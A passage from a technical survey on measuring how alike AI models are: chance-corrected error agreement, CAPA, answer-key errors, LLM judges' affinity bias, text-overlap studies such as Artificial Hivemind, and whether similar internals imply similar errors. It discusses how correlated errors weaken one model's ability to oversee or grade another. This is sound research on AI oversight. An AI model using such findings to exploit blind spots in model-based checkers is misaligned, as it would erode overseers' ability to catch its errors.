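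*Error consistency*, which Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people, removes that effect. It starts from the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, here 90 out of 100. Two unrelated models that were each 90% accurate would be expected to reach 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, by chance. The score is the excess over chance, 0.08, divided by the largest possible excess, 0.18, which gives 0.44. It ignores which wrong answers the models give, so it would be the same if A and B had chosen different options on all five questions that both missed.

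*Wrong-answer agreement* is calculated from only those five questions. The models match on four of them, whereas chance alone would give a match on about a third if wrong answers were spread evenly over the three wrong options. Kim and colleagues used this measure. When the models are accurate, there are few questions to compare, and two unrelated models would match on at least four out of five about once in 22 tries.

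*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces *chance adjusted probabilistic agreement* (CAPA). It has the same form as error consistency but starts from raw agreement, so two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. For two models that are each 90% accurate on four-option questions, the chance level is 0.9 × 0.9 for shared correct answers plus 0.1 × 0.1 × 1/3 for shared wrong ones, or 0.813.

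The last two scores come from Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They leave out the 85 questions that both models got right, and ask how often the models give the same wrong answer on the 15 that at least one of them missed. If the models' error rates are p and q, and h is the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match, the chance level is

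pq / (p + q − pq) × h

With p and q at 0.1 and h at 1/3, this is 0.018. Tieman and Markou estimate h for each question from the wrong answers of all the other models in the study, instead of assuming it is 1/3. They also have each model answer every question five times and compare all 25 pairings of two models' answers.

Wrong-answer agreement is much higher than the other corrected scores because it leaves out the ten questions that only one model missed. Those ten matter most to someone who wants to use B as a backup for A. B is right on half the questions that A gets wrong, but none of the six scores shows this rate directly.

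Unequal accuracy limits how high some scores can go. If A is 90% accurate and B only 70%, error consistency cannot exceed 0.41, even if B misses every question that A misses. With yes/no questions, two wrong answers always match, so wrong-answer agreement is always 1 and CAPA with hard answers equals error consistency. Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, put 3,000 yes/no questions about writing systems to four models from four companies, and all four were wrong on 172 of them. The direction of those errors is more informative than their agreement, because the models wrongly credited a script with a feature 3.9 times as often as they wrongly denied it one.

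### What probabilities add to CAPA

"Hard answers" means giving probability 1 to the option each model chose. The full version of CAPA uses the probabilities that the models assign to the options. For each question, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products, which gives the chance that answers drawn at random from the two models would match. To calculate the chance level, it replaces each model's accuracy with the average probability that the model gives the correct option. The full version can therefore distinguish a model that gives an answer 99% probability from one that gives it 51%.

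CAPA's drawback is that an unsure model scores low even against itself. Suppose a model is 90% accurate and always assigns 70% probability to its preferred option and 10% to each of the other three. Its CAPA with an exact copy is 0.12. If it assigned 95% to its preferred option and split the rest evenly, the CAPA would be 0.63, even though its answers would be the same. If more capable models are also more confident, CAPA can rise with capability for that reason alone. Goel and colleagues repeated their main analyses with other measures and found the same trends, though CAPA showed them most clearly.

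### How often real models share wrong answers

Kim and colleagues measured wrong-answer agreement on two public leaderboards. Agreement was 0.60 on the one with four-option questions. On the other, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options, and agreement averaged 0.42, compared with 0.127 by chance. Dividing the excess over chance by the largest possible excess, as error consistency does, narrows the gap between the two results, giving 0.40 for the four-option leaderboard and 0.34 for the ten-option one. Agreement exceeded chance for 97.5% of pairs on the four-option leaderboard and every pair on the ten-option one. Sharing a developer added about 7 points of agreement on the ten-option leaderboard but only 2 on the four-option one.

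Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, had already found the pattern among 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a hard test with up to ten options per question. Every pair of models gave the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict, by at least 3 standard deviations, and the median pair did so by 13. Those figures rule out luck, but they don't measure how large the excess is, because they grow with the number of questions, and the median pair shared about 4,600 errors.

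Studies from 2026 find the same thing in other kinds of tests:

- Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, gave 1,500 four-option questions about images to three models. When two were wrong, they chose the same option in 64 to 74% of cases. After the researchers shuffled the questions to break the pairing, the figure was 26 to 27%.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of the 15 was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.
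- On 369 hard questions from financial analysts' exams, *FinExam-10K* (2026) finds that the most popular wrong option drew a median of 92% of the wrong answers. If wrong answers had fallen at random, the median would have been about 61%.

There are exceptions. On two visual puzzle tasks in *Mind's Eye* (2026), wrong answers were spread roughly evenly over the wrong options.

### Whether better models share more errors

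Both large 2025 studies report that wrong-answer agreement rises with accuracy. On the four-option leaderboard, Kim and colleagues' regression predicts agreement of 0.60 for two unrelated models of average accuracy and 0.74 when both are one standard deviation above average. On the ten-option leaderboard, the predicted agreement rises only from 0.40 to 0.45.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 public models into five groups by accuracy, then computed each model's average CAPA with the models in its group from other developers. Comparing within groups avoids the ceiling that unequal accuracy creates. CAPA rose strongly with accuracy on MMLU-Pro and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and models built on Mamba, an alternative to the Transformer, were not clearly an exception to it.

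The best evidence on recent models comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which had models judge the better of two responses and compared their choices with reference labels. On 400 RewardBench pairs, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 matched about 92% of the labels, and their errors correlated at 0.56. Five small open models matched 66%, with an error correlation of 0.20. (When two models are equally accurate, the correlation of their errors equals error consistency, so the answer sheet's figure is 0.44.) Judges from different frontier companies were about as correlated as three Gemini models were. The correlation between frontier and open judges was 0.07.

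Accuracy cannot be the whole explanation. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about which response is safer, the same three frontier judges were only 71% accurate, with a correlation of 0.60, and the open models were 65% accurate, with a correlation of 0.29.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) seems to show that more capable models make less similar errors. It tested twelve models on commonsense questions containing a misleading cue. Failures overlapped most among the weaker open models, and Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable of the twelve, was the least similar to the rest. But the study measured overlap by dividing the number of questions both models failed by the number at least one failed, without correcting for accuracy. On this measure, two models with independent errors would score 0.43 if each failed 60% of questions, but 0.05 if each failed 10%. Strong models therefore look distinctive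 even if their errors are no more independent than those of weaker models.

These measures don't show why the errors coincide. A test with a few hard questions produces shared errors even between models with nothing else in common. Suppose 80 of the 100 questions on the answer sheet are so easy that every model gets them right, and each model independently has an even chance of getting each of the other 20 right. Two such models would each miss about 10 questions, with about 5 in common, so their error consistency would be 0.44, the same as for A and B.

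However, difficulty does not seem to explain the trend with accuracy. Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, which they estimated from the open models' errors. After the adjustment, the average correlation between frontier judges barely changed on RewardBench (from 0.465 to 0.467) and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on PKU-SafeRLHF. This adjustment would miss questions that are easy for small models and hard for frontier ones, though there are probably few of those.

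### Tempting wrong options

Exam writers base wrong options on plausible mistakes, and *FinExam-10K* cautions that this alone could lead many models to choose the same wrong option. In *DialToM* (2026), a test of reasoning about what speakers in a dialogue will do next, ordinary human participants' wrong answers also clustered on a single option.

Tempting wrong options could make shared errors rise with capability if they mislead only capable models. *ADAGE* (2026), a test of analogies in Arabic, Japanese and Amharic, has some wrong options that nearly match the right one and others chosen at random. The 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 chose the near matches 16.2 percentage points more often than the random ones. The 270-million-parameter version chose both about equally often, as a model that guesses would. Some of the rise in shared errors may therefore come from capable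 models choosing wrong options that were designed to mislead. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure and CAPA treat all wrong options alike and miss this effect.

*ADAGE* also reports that the most popular wrong option drew 53 to 65% of wrong answers, compared with 33% for an even spread. That baseline is too low, because if only three models miss a question and choose at random, the most popular wrong option takes 63% of their answers on average. *FinExam-10K* makes the proper comparison, and its gap between 92% and 61% is more convincing.

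Tieman and Markou's baseline uses other models' wrong answers to the same question, so it can separate agreement caused by tempting options from a resemblance between two particular models. Shuffling the questions, as Degtiarev and colleagues did, cannot separate them because it removes both. If two wrong answers from other models match 80% of the time on the questions A and B both missed, then A and B's wrong-answer agreement of 0.80 is no more than any two models would show. The corrected score for shared wrong answers still drops only from 0.25 to 0.23, because most of it comes from A and B missing the same questions, and the baseline does not correct for question difficulty.

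Tieman and Markou applied the measure to 38 models on ten benchmarks, and the average pair scored about 0.14. On the eight benchmarks with fixed options, it ranked model pairs much as CAPA did, with rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.98. Correcting for tempting options therefore changes the scores more than the ranking of pairs. Tieman and Markou controlled for capability and did not test whether the score rises with it.

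Whether to apply the correction depends on the use. When one model is used to check another, a tempting wrong option that all models choose is still a shared mistake, and correcting for it would hide the risk that the checker misses the error. The correction is useful for testing whether two models are more alike than models in general.

Models may also prefer an answer letter regardless of the content. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for patterns in the errors of 24 models beyond differences in overall skill. The largest pattern stayed with the letter when Ali rotated the options. It depended on one model, Llama-3.2-1B, and only a smaller effect remained without it. Other patterns arose because all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same example questions. Rotating the options and changing the seed are easy ways to rule out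 these causes.

### Wrong answer keys

When a benchmark's answer key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer count as sharing an error. Bradley found seven MMLU-Pro questions on which at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same option marked wrong. For six of the seven, either the key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

Later checks had more mixed results. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models gave the same answer to each of six science questions and were marked wrong. Two of these were grading failures, since the answer was correct but in a different format. The other four errors came from shared habits. On one question, all four models gave an energy per mole, 1,900 kJ/mol, where the key had the same quantity per gram. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) describes a manual check of three suspicious questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test.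 The check found independent evidence that the answer key was wrong on one question. Another question was ambiguous, and the third listed the same wrong option twice.

The question itself can also be corrupted. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) traced an odd result in Bengali to an item with corrupted text. Models reasoned about the item at length and reached the answer that the corrupted version supports.

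Such items could be common enough to matter. On 134 of the 1,500 image questions (8.9%), all the models whose answers Degtiarev and colleagues could read agreed on the same option against the key. The researchers call these items candidates for review rather than errors in the key, because models share mistakes. The rate is of the same order as the error rate other researchers found by having people relabel the test. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used response patterns across many models to flag items in tests of reward models, which score the quality of responses. Wrong or subjective labels appeared on 81% of the flagged items, compared with 3% of the others.

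These errors are fairly harmless for ranking models. As *BigO(Bench)* (2025) points out, a wrong label lowers all models' scores together, so its effect mostly cancels in the difference between two scores. It doesn't cancel in a measure of shared errors. Suppose A and B gave the same answer on four questions where the key marks them wrong, but the key is mistaken on two of these and both models were right. With a corrected key, error consistency falls from 0.44 to 0.32, wrong-answer agreement from 0.80 to 0.67, CAPA from 0.41 to 0.27 and the corrected score for shared wrong answers from 0.25 to 0.14. Raw agreement stays at 0.89 because it doesn't use the key.

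The distortion grows with accuracy because a better model makes fewer real errors, so false ones make up a larger share of the total. The next table shows the scores two models would get if their real errors were independent and spread evenly over three wrong options, and the answer key were wrong on 2% of questions. With a perfect key, wrong-answer agreement would be 0.33 in every row and the other scores would be 0. The last column assumes that the other models used to set the baseline are as accurate as the pair.

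| Real accuracy of both models | Error consistency | Wrong-answer agreement | CAPA, hard answers | Shared wrong answers, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 90% | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 95% | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.14 |

A few wrong labels are enough to make better models appear to share more errors, because these models tend to choose the truly correct option and are marked wrong together. Wrong-answer agreement is the measure most sensitive to this. A baseline taken from other models removes only part of the effect, by accounting for how often those models also choose the truly correct option.

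The 2025 study by Goel and colleagues used tests on which even the best models scored far below full marks. At 60% accuracy, having 2% of the labels wrong would add almost nothing to CAPA, so their trend is unlikely to be an artifact of the answer key. Wrong labels could explain part of the steeper rise that Kim and colleagues found in their 2025 study on the four-option leaderboard, because some models there missed only about a fifth of the questions.

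Label errors can distort the error correlation most for the frontier judges. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of label errors by flipping 1 to 10% of the reference labels at random, and the average correlation changed only from 0.208 to 0.226. But they ran this test on the open models, which make so many real errors that a few false ones have little effect. If 5% of the RewardBench labels were wrong and the judges' real errors were independent, the measured errors of judges that match 66% of the labels would correlate at 0.03. For judges that match 92%, the correlation would be 0.56, which is also the correlation measured for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

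The correlation of 0.07 between frontier and open judges limits how much wrong labels can explain, because they would raise that correlation too. At most roughly 4% of the labels could be wrong, which would account for about 0.40 of the 0.56. This is a rough bound from 400 pairs, but it suggests that frontier judges share some real errors and that the true correlation could be much lower than the published one. On PKU-SafeRLHF, about a quarter of the labels would have to be wrong to produce the correlation of 0.60. That could happen only if the models share a standard of safety that differs from the annotators'.

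Deleting every question on which the models unanimously reject the key removes real shared errors along with the false ones, so it gives only a lower bound. The score on all questions is closer to an upper bound. Narrowing the range requires people to check the flagged questions. None of these studies uses a key checked this way to trace the trend with capability on 2026 models.

| Measure | Corrects for accuracy | Separates different wrong answers | Corrects for tempting options | Corrects for a wrong key |
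|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | No | Yes | No | Doesn't use the key |
| Error consistency | Yes | No | Ignores which option | No |
| Wrong-answer agreement | Only by leaving out correct answers | Yes | No | No |
| CAPA | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Shared wrong answers, corrected | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part |

### Estimates and forecasts

Questions without answer options have no tempting wrong option that could lead models to the same error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* tests 15 models on one such kind of question, rough numerical estimates. Two models' average errors on each question, measured in powers of ten, correlated at 0.83, partly because of a few questions with enormous or tiny answers. All 15 models also overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. After the researchers removed this common tendency, the correlation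 was still between 0.60 and 0.69, depending on how they handled the extreme questions. They flagged 5.5% of the answer key as possibly wrong, but leaving those questions out changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%. These small models therefore share errors even when there is no tempting option and the key is mostly right. Models from the same family were not clearly more alike than the rest.

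Forecasts have a reliable answer key, because the event either happens or it doesn't, but sharing that outcome can make models' errors correlate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, which reported the 0.77 correlation between models' forecasting errors, used 568 yes/no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and defined an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. Both models' errors subtract the same outcome, so when an unlikely event happens, both models get a large error in the same direction, even if they reasoned independently.

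The size of this effect can be estimated from the average squared errors, which were 0.084 for the site's human crowd and 0.16 to 0.18 for the models. If the crowd's forecasts were about as good as possible, and each model departed from them independently, the models' errors would still correlate at about 0.5. The observed correlation was 0.77, which suggests that the models also tend to depart from the crowd in the same direction. Other work found that people's errors correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. If people forecast the same yes/no questions, the shared outcomes would make their errors correlate too, so the difference between people and models is probably smaller than it looks.

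A correlation also leaves out errors that are the same on every question. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are old models by now, all overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and this shared bias does not affect the 0.77 correlation.

### Models that judge other models

Shared errors inflate the score when one model grades another. Suppose a judge answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and marks another model's answer as correct when it matches the judge's own. The other model answers 60 questions correctly, all among the judge's 90, and gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 8 of the 10 questions the judge misses. The judge will report an accuracy of 68% instead of 60%. In tests on real models, Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company, and underrated more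 accurate ones.

Goel and colleagues tested whether judges give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. Nine judges marked 39 models' free-form answers to 8,707 questions as right or wrong, without seeing a solution. The researchers measured similarity by computing CAPA on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. The judges' scores correlated with similarity at 0.84 on average. When the researchers controlled for the graded model's accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as right, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions (51% versus 41%).

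Goel and colleagues call this an affinity bias, by analogy with interviewers who prefer candidates like themselves. A judge that can only compare an answer with its own will show this bias without having any such preference, because its score will be close to raw agreement. The same mechanism would explain their training result, in which a larger model trained on a smaller model's labels improved more when the two were less similar. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy.

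Kim and colleagues also simulated job markets in which up to 20 firms each used a different model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the firms' rankings were independent, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview from any of 20 firms. With language models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates whom every firm was right to reject. Telling them apart from applicants rejected because of a shared error requires a reliable answer key, as it does on a test. Here, the key would have to come from people who read the applications.

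## Overlap between free-form texts

Most requests to a language model, such as those for a cover letter or a list of ideas, have no reference answer. Raw agreement doesn't need one, but two long answers almost never match exactly. Other methods measure how much two texts overlap in their words, their meaning, or the patterns that a compression program can exploit.

### Words, embeddings and compression

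Suppose three models each write a metaphor about time. Model A writes "Time is a river that carries everyone away", model B writes "Time is a thief that robs everyone blind", and model C writes "The hours flow downstream and never come back".

The simplest measure of word overlap, the Jaccard index, divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number that appear in either. A and B share 5 of 11 words, so they score 0.45. A and C share none and score 0, although both compare time to a river. Two common variants consider word order. BLEU counts the short phrases, usually of one to four words, that appear in both texts. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that both contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. For A and B, that sequence is five words out of eight, which gives 0.63. All three measures detect copying well but are poor at detecting paraphrase.

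An embedding model is a network that turns a text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. The usual score for two lists u and v is their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The same embedding model processes both texts, so their coordinates correspond and the comparison doesn't need to ignore rotations. Suppose the first coordinate represents a metaphor about time, the second mentions of rivers, and the third mentions of thieves, although real embeddings are rarely this tidy. If A is (3, 2, 0), B is (3, 0, 2) and C is (3, 1, 0), then A and C have a cosine similarity of 0.96, while A and B have one of 9/13, or 0.69. The similarity between A and B comes entirely from the subject the prompt gave them.

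Compression distance uses the fact that a compression program saves space on repeated patterns. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and C(xy) the compressed length of x and y joined together, the *normalized compression distance* is

NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}

Suppose two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 bytes together. Their normalized compression distance is (700 − 400) / 500, or 0.6. It would be 1 if compressing them together saved nothing, and close to 0 if they were identical. The result depends on the compressor. Tieman and Markou use PPMd, which predicts each byte from the preceding ones and updates its predictions as it reads. In their tests, PPMd gained three to four times as much as three other compressors from shared patterns that were not literal repeats.

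### The Artificial Hivemind and its baseline

The best-known study of overlap between models' texts is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers selected 100 open-ended requests from about 26,000 they had collected from real chatbot conversations. More than 70 models answered each one 50 times, with settings that allowed a lot of randomness. The paper reports 25 of the models in detail. The average cosine similarity between one model's answers to the same prompt exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models' answers, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

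Some of the overlap was verbatim. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing a phone case, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page. The 50 most similar answers to each prompt came from about eight models on average.

As a reference, Jiang and colleagues give the similarity of randomly paired answers, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. But these pairs mostly answer different prompts, so they share neither subject nor format. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, built a stricter baseline from answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, like those of models A and B. They used answers from 43 of the original models and separated the ideas in two ways, by clustering the embeddings and by having Claude Fable 5 label the texts. With the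 same embedding model as the original study, the scores are:

| Answers compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Different prompts | median 0.11 |
| Same prompt, different ideas | median 0.70 or 0.72, depending on the method |
| Same prompt, different models | average 0.71 to 0.82 |
| Same prompt, one model repeatedly | average above 0.8 in 79% of cases |

The lowest averages for different models are therefore about the same as the scores for different ideas. High scores were still more common in the original study, where 61.2% of pairs scored above 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, compared with 20% to 32% of the different-idea pairs. But the 61.2% describes repeated answers from single models, so it is better evidence that models repeat themselves than that they resemble each other.

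The count of eight models is also hard to interpret without a baseline. If the 25 models were completely distinct, the count would be 1, while Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that a random draw of 50 answers would contain about 22 models. Eight is closer to the count for distinct models.

The original paper's main illustration was a plot of metaphors about time, in which the answers formed two groups, one around rivers and one around weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues labeled 2,150 of the original study's answers and found that 90.2% mentioned a river and only 3.3% mentioned weaving, so the answers were even more concentrated than the two groups suggest. However, time was one of the least varied of the twelve subjects they tested on newer models. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, so the plot alone cannot show that models are less varied than people.

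### Answers from people

Testing that claim requires human answers to the same prompts. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and 22 language models. To avoid counting close relatives, they based their statistical tests on seven models from different companies. They measured distance as 1 minus cosine similarity, so higher numbers mean more varied answers:

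| Task | Average distance between models | Average distance between people |
|---|---|---|
| List creative uses for an everyday object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Write a chain of up to 20 words, each prompted by the last | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| List ten words as unrelated as possible | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models' individual answers were about as original as people's, but they overlapped more with each other. The models also shared many more words than people did. Five Llama models were hardly closer to each other (0.441) than unrelated models were (0.445). A system prompt that demanded bold answers and promised a $200 reward raised the models' average distance on the first task from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below people's 0.738. The journal version, *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026), reaches the same conclusion.

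Answer length explains some of the gap between models and people. An early version of the first task's prompt led the models to write longer answers than people, and the models' distance was 0.427. When the researchers kept only one-word uses, the distances were 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, which halves the gap but still leaves a large one. Wenger and Kenett call the effect of answer structure small, but this comparison suggests that phrasing accounts for a substantial part of the difference on this task.

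Comparing human answers with each other also shows how high a score can reasonably be. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) compares how people and models complete 846 analogies. The average embeddings of two random halves of the human answers had a similarity of 0.898. The closest model, GPT-5-mini, scored 0.825 against people. This is 0.073 below the similarity between the two human halves, which is itself 0.102 below the maximum of 1.

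Human-written answers are becoming hard to collect because online participants may use chatbots. Schaeffer and colleagues abandoned a small pilot when they suspected that language models had written most of the answers. Wenger and Kenett removed 12 suspicious participants and found that the remaining answers were about as varied as answers collected before chatbots were common.

### One model's repeated answers

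Asking one model the same question repeatedly gives another useful baseline. If answers from two models are as alike as two answers from one, the text gives no sign that the models differ. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, build this into a score:

N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within)

Each D is an average distance. D_within is for repeated answers from one model, D_between for answers from two models to the same prompt, and D_random for randomly paired answers. N is 1 if two models are as similar as one model is to itself, and 0 if they are no more similar than random pairs. The researchers collected at least 30 answers from each of 18 models to 279 open-ended prompts, after removing instructions about style or format:

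| Measure | D_within | D_between | D_random | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.736 | 0.822 | 0.910 | 0.505 |
| BLEU | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Use of headers | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
| Opening phrases | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that models say similar things in different words. But the same caution applies to the 0.905 as to the Hivemind's baseline, because D_random comes mostly from answers to different prompts. If answers with different ideas had a distance of 0.30 here too, as they did with the other embedding model, replacing 0.895 with that distance would lower N to 0.62.

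### Prompt, style and the embedding model

The wording of the prompt can change how varied the answers are. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models for a metaphor and told them either to write as a poet known for startling imagery or to avoid what most models would write. Either instruction lowered the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers from 0.48 to about 0.35, but the number of distinct ideas did not change significantly. A text similarity score, like a CKA score, therefore holds only for the inputs used.

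A model's house style, such as its usual length, headings and opening phrases, affects word overlap and compression, which work directly on the characters, more than it affects embeddings. Style hardly affects embedding scores when the subjects differ: answers to different prompts scored 0.111 when they came from one model and 0.109 when they came from different models. It is unknown whether a style shared by all models raises the score between answers to the same prompt, because testing this would require human answers.

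Embedding similarity can also miss differences that people notice. Qiu and colleagues had eight people rate 90 pairs of answers, with three ratings per pair. Embedding similarity had a rank correlation of 0.417 with their ratings of similarity in meaning. Its correlation with their ratings of similarity in form was 0.140, which was not statistically significant. A method that matches the answers sentence by sentence, using the same embedding model, had a correlation of 0.606 with the ratings of meaning. One pair scored 0.852 by embedding, but people gave it 2 out of 5 for overall similarity.

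Scales differ between embedding models, so a threshold such as 0.8 does not carry over from one to another. A baseline computed with the same embedding model can also change how a score is interpreted. In Tieman and Markou's data, average distances between different models ranged from 0.159 to 0.388, while repeated answers from the same model were 0.197 apart on average. Some pairs of models were therefore about as close as a typical model's repeated answers are to each other.

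The choice of measure also affects whether models seem to be converging. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, pairing models that different companies released at about the same time. The average embedding distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the task of listing creative uses, but only from about 0.34 to 0.32 on the 100 Hivemind prompts. Qiu and colleagues followed five model families from 2024 to 2026 and also found convergence when they compared embeddings. But the models moved apart on 14 of the 21 measures where the distance between them changed significantly. Each model's repeated answers became more alike on 17 of 22 measures.

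### Do models that write differently make different mistakes?

A text measure needs no answer key, so it would be more useful if it could predict shared errors. Tieman and Markou tested this with the 38 models from the previous section (703 pairs). Each model answered the 100 Hivemind prompts 50 times, for about 190,000 answers. For each pair of models and each prompt, they computed the compression distance between the two models' first answers, then their second answers, and so on, and averaged the results.

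This raw distance partly reflects which characters each model uses and how often. To control for that, the researchers scrambled the bytes of every answer 20 times, which preserves its length and byte frequencies but destroys the order. They computed the same distance on the scrambled answers and, for each prompt, fitted a straight line that predicts the raw distance from the scrambled one. The controlled distance is the raw distance minus this prediction, so it is positive when two models' texts differ more than their byte frequencies predict. For example, a Granite and a Hermes model had nearly the same raw distance (0.675) as GPT-5.6 and Grok (0.678), but the controlled distances were −0.047 and +0.013, respectively.

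The outcome to predict was each pair's chance-corrected score for shared wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and the mathematics tests GSM8K and AIME. For each benchmark, the researchers computed a partial rank correlation. This ranks all pairs on each quantity, removes the part that the control variables predict, and correlates what is left. A negative value means that models with more distant texts share fewer errors. The table gives averages over the ten benchmarks:

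| Distance between two models' texts | Controls | Correlation with shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Raw compression distance | Accuracy | +0.101 |
| Compression distance of scrambled text | Accuracy | +0.150 |
| Controlled compression distance | Accuracy | −0.148 |
| Embedding distance | Accuracy | −0.019 |
| Controlled compression distance | Accuracy and embedding distance | −0.216 |
| Embedding distance | Accuracy and controlled compression distance | +0.160 |

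"Accuracy" here covers both the pair's average accuracy and the gap between the two models. The main result is −0.216, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122. It was negative on all ten benchmarks and strongest on the hardest ones, at −0.452 on Humanity's Last Exam and −0.340 on GPQA. Embedding distance alone showed no clear relation, with an interval from −0.108 to +0.070. The +0.160 in the last row is hard to interpret because the two distances are strongly correlated (0.789), so the adjustment leaves little of the embedding distance.

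A correlation of −0.216 is weak. Controlled compression distance accounts for about 5% of the variation in rank that remains after the adjustments. If two pairs of models are alike in accuracy and embedding distance, and the quantities follow roughly a bell curve, the pair with the more distant texts will share fewer errors about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Group averages differ more clearly. Without adjustment for accuracy, the average score for shared errors fell from 0.167 among the pairs with the closest texts to 0.086 among the most distant fifth.

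The ten negative results are also weaker evidence than they seem, because all ten benchmarks used the same 38 models and so are not independent tests. The interval for the average reflects only variation between benchmarks. The interval for the individual benchmark excluded zero on four of the ten. The size of the effect also depends on how the researchers adjusted for accuracy. With embedding distance left out, the correlation was about −0.14 when they adjusted by rank, −0.11 when they fitted a curve and −0.03 when they fitted a straight line. They prefer ranks because the relationship between accuracy and shared errors is not linear, which is reasonable.

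The main analysis did not control for developer, and models from one developer may share both writing habits and mistakes, which could explain some of the relation between compression distance and shared errors. If so, compression distance could still help detect common origins that a company does not disclose. The researchers compared PPMd with three other compressors on a small sample and found similar rankings of model pairs (correlations of 0.88 to 0.96), but they did not repeat the test on shared errors with those compressors.

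The result suggests that, within this group of models, those whose texts differ more in character order share somewhat fewer errors on average. Embedding similarity does not detect this relationship. The result does not justify choosing a particular model as a checker just because its writing looks different, and Tieman and Markou leave open whether combining distant models improves results. A few hundred questions with reliable answers are enough to measure shared errors directly.

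## Whether similar internals mean similar errors

Researchers often infer similar errors from similar internals, and vice versa. Li and colleagues warn that models with similar representations could make consistent errors. Goel and colleagues cite an earlier argument that models with similar mechanisms make similar mistakes, so comparing mistakes can substitute for comparing mechanisms. Neither group tested the link. If it held, someone could look for an independent checker by comparing models' activations, without an answer key.

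### Different internals, same answers

Two networks can give identical outputs although their hidden layers look unrelated. In the cat, dog and truck example, models A and C had a CKA of 0.05. Suppose A's last layer computes a truck score by subtracting unit 1 from unit 2. C can compute the same score with different weights:

| Input | A's units | A: unit 2 − unit 1 | C's units | C: 15 × unit 1 − 130 × unit 2 − 5 |
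|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 5, 0 | −5 | 0, 0 | −5 |
| dog | 5, 5 | 0 | 9, 1 | 0 |
| truck | 0, 10 | 10 | 1, 0 | 10 |

This works for any invertible linear map. Let h be A's list of activations for an input and w the weights of its last layer, so the output is wh. If another network's activations are Qh, for an invertible matrix Q, its last layer can use the weights wQ⁻¹, which gives the output wQ⁻¹Qh = wh. If the activations are also shifted, a constant such as the −5 can cancel the shift. The two networks then give the same output, and so make the same mistakes, on every input for which this relation holds.

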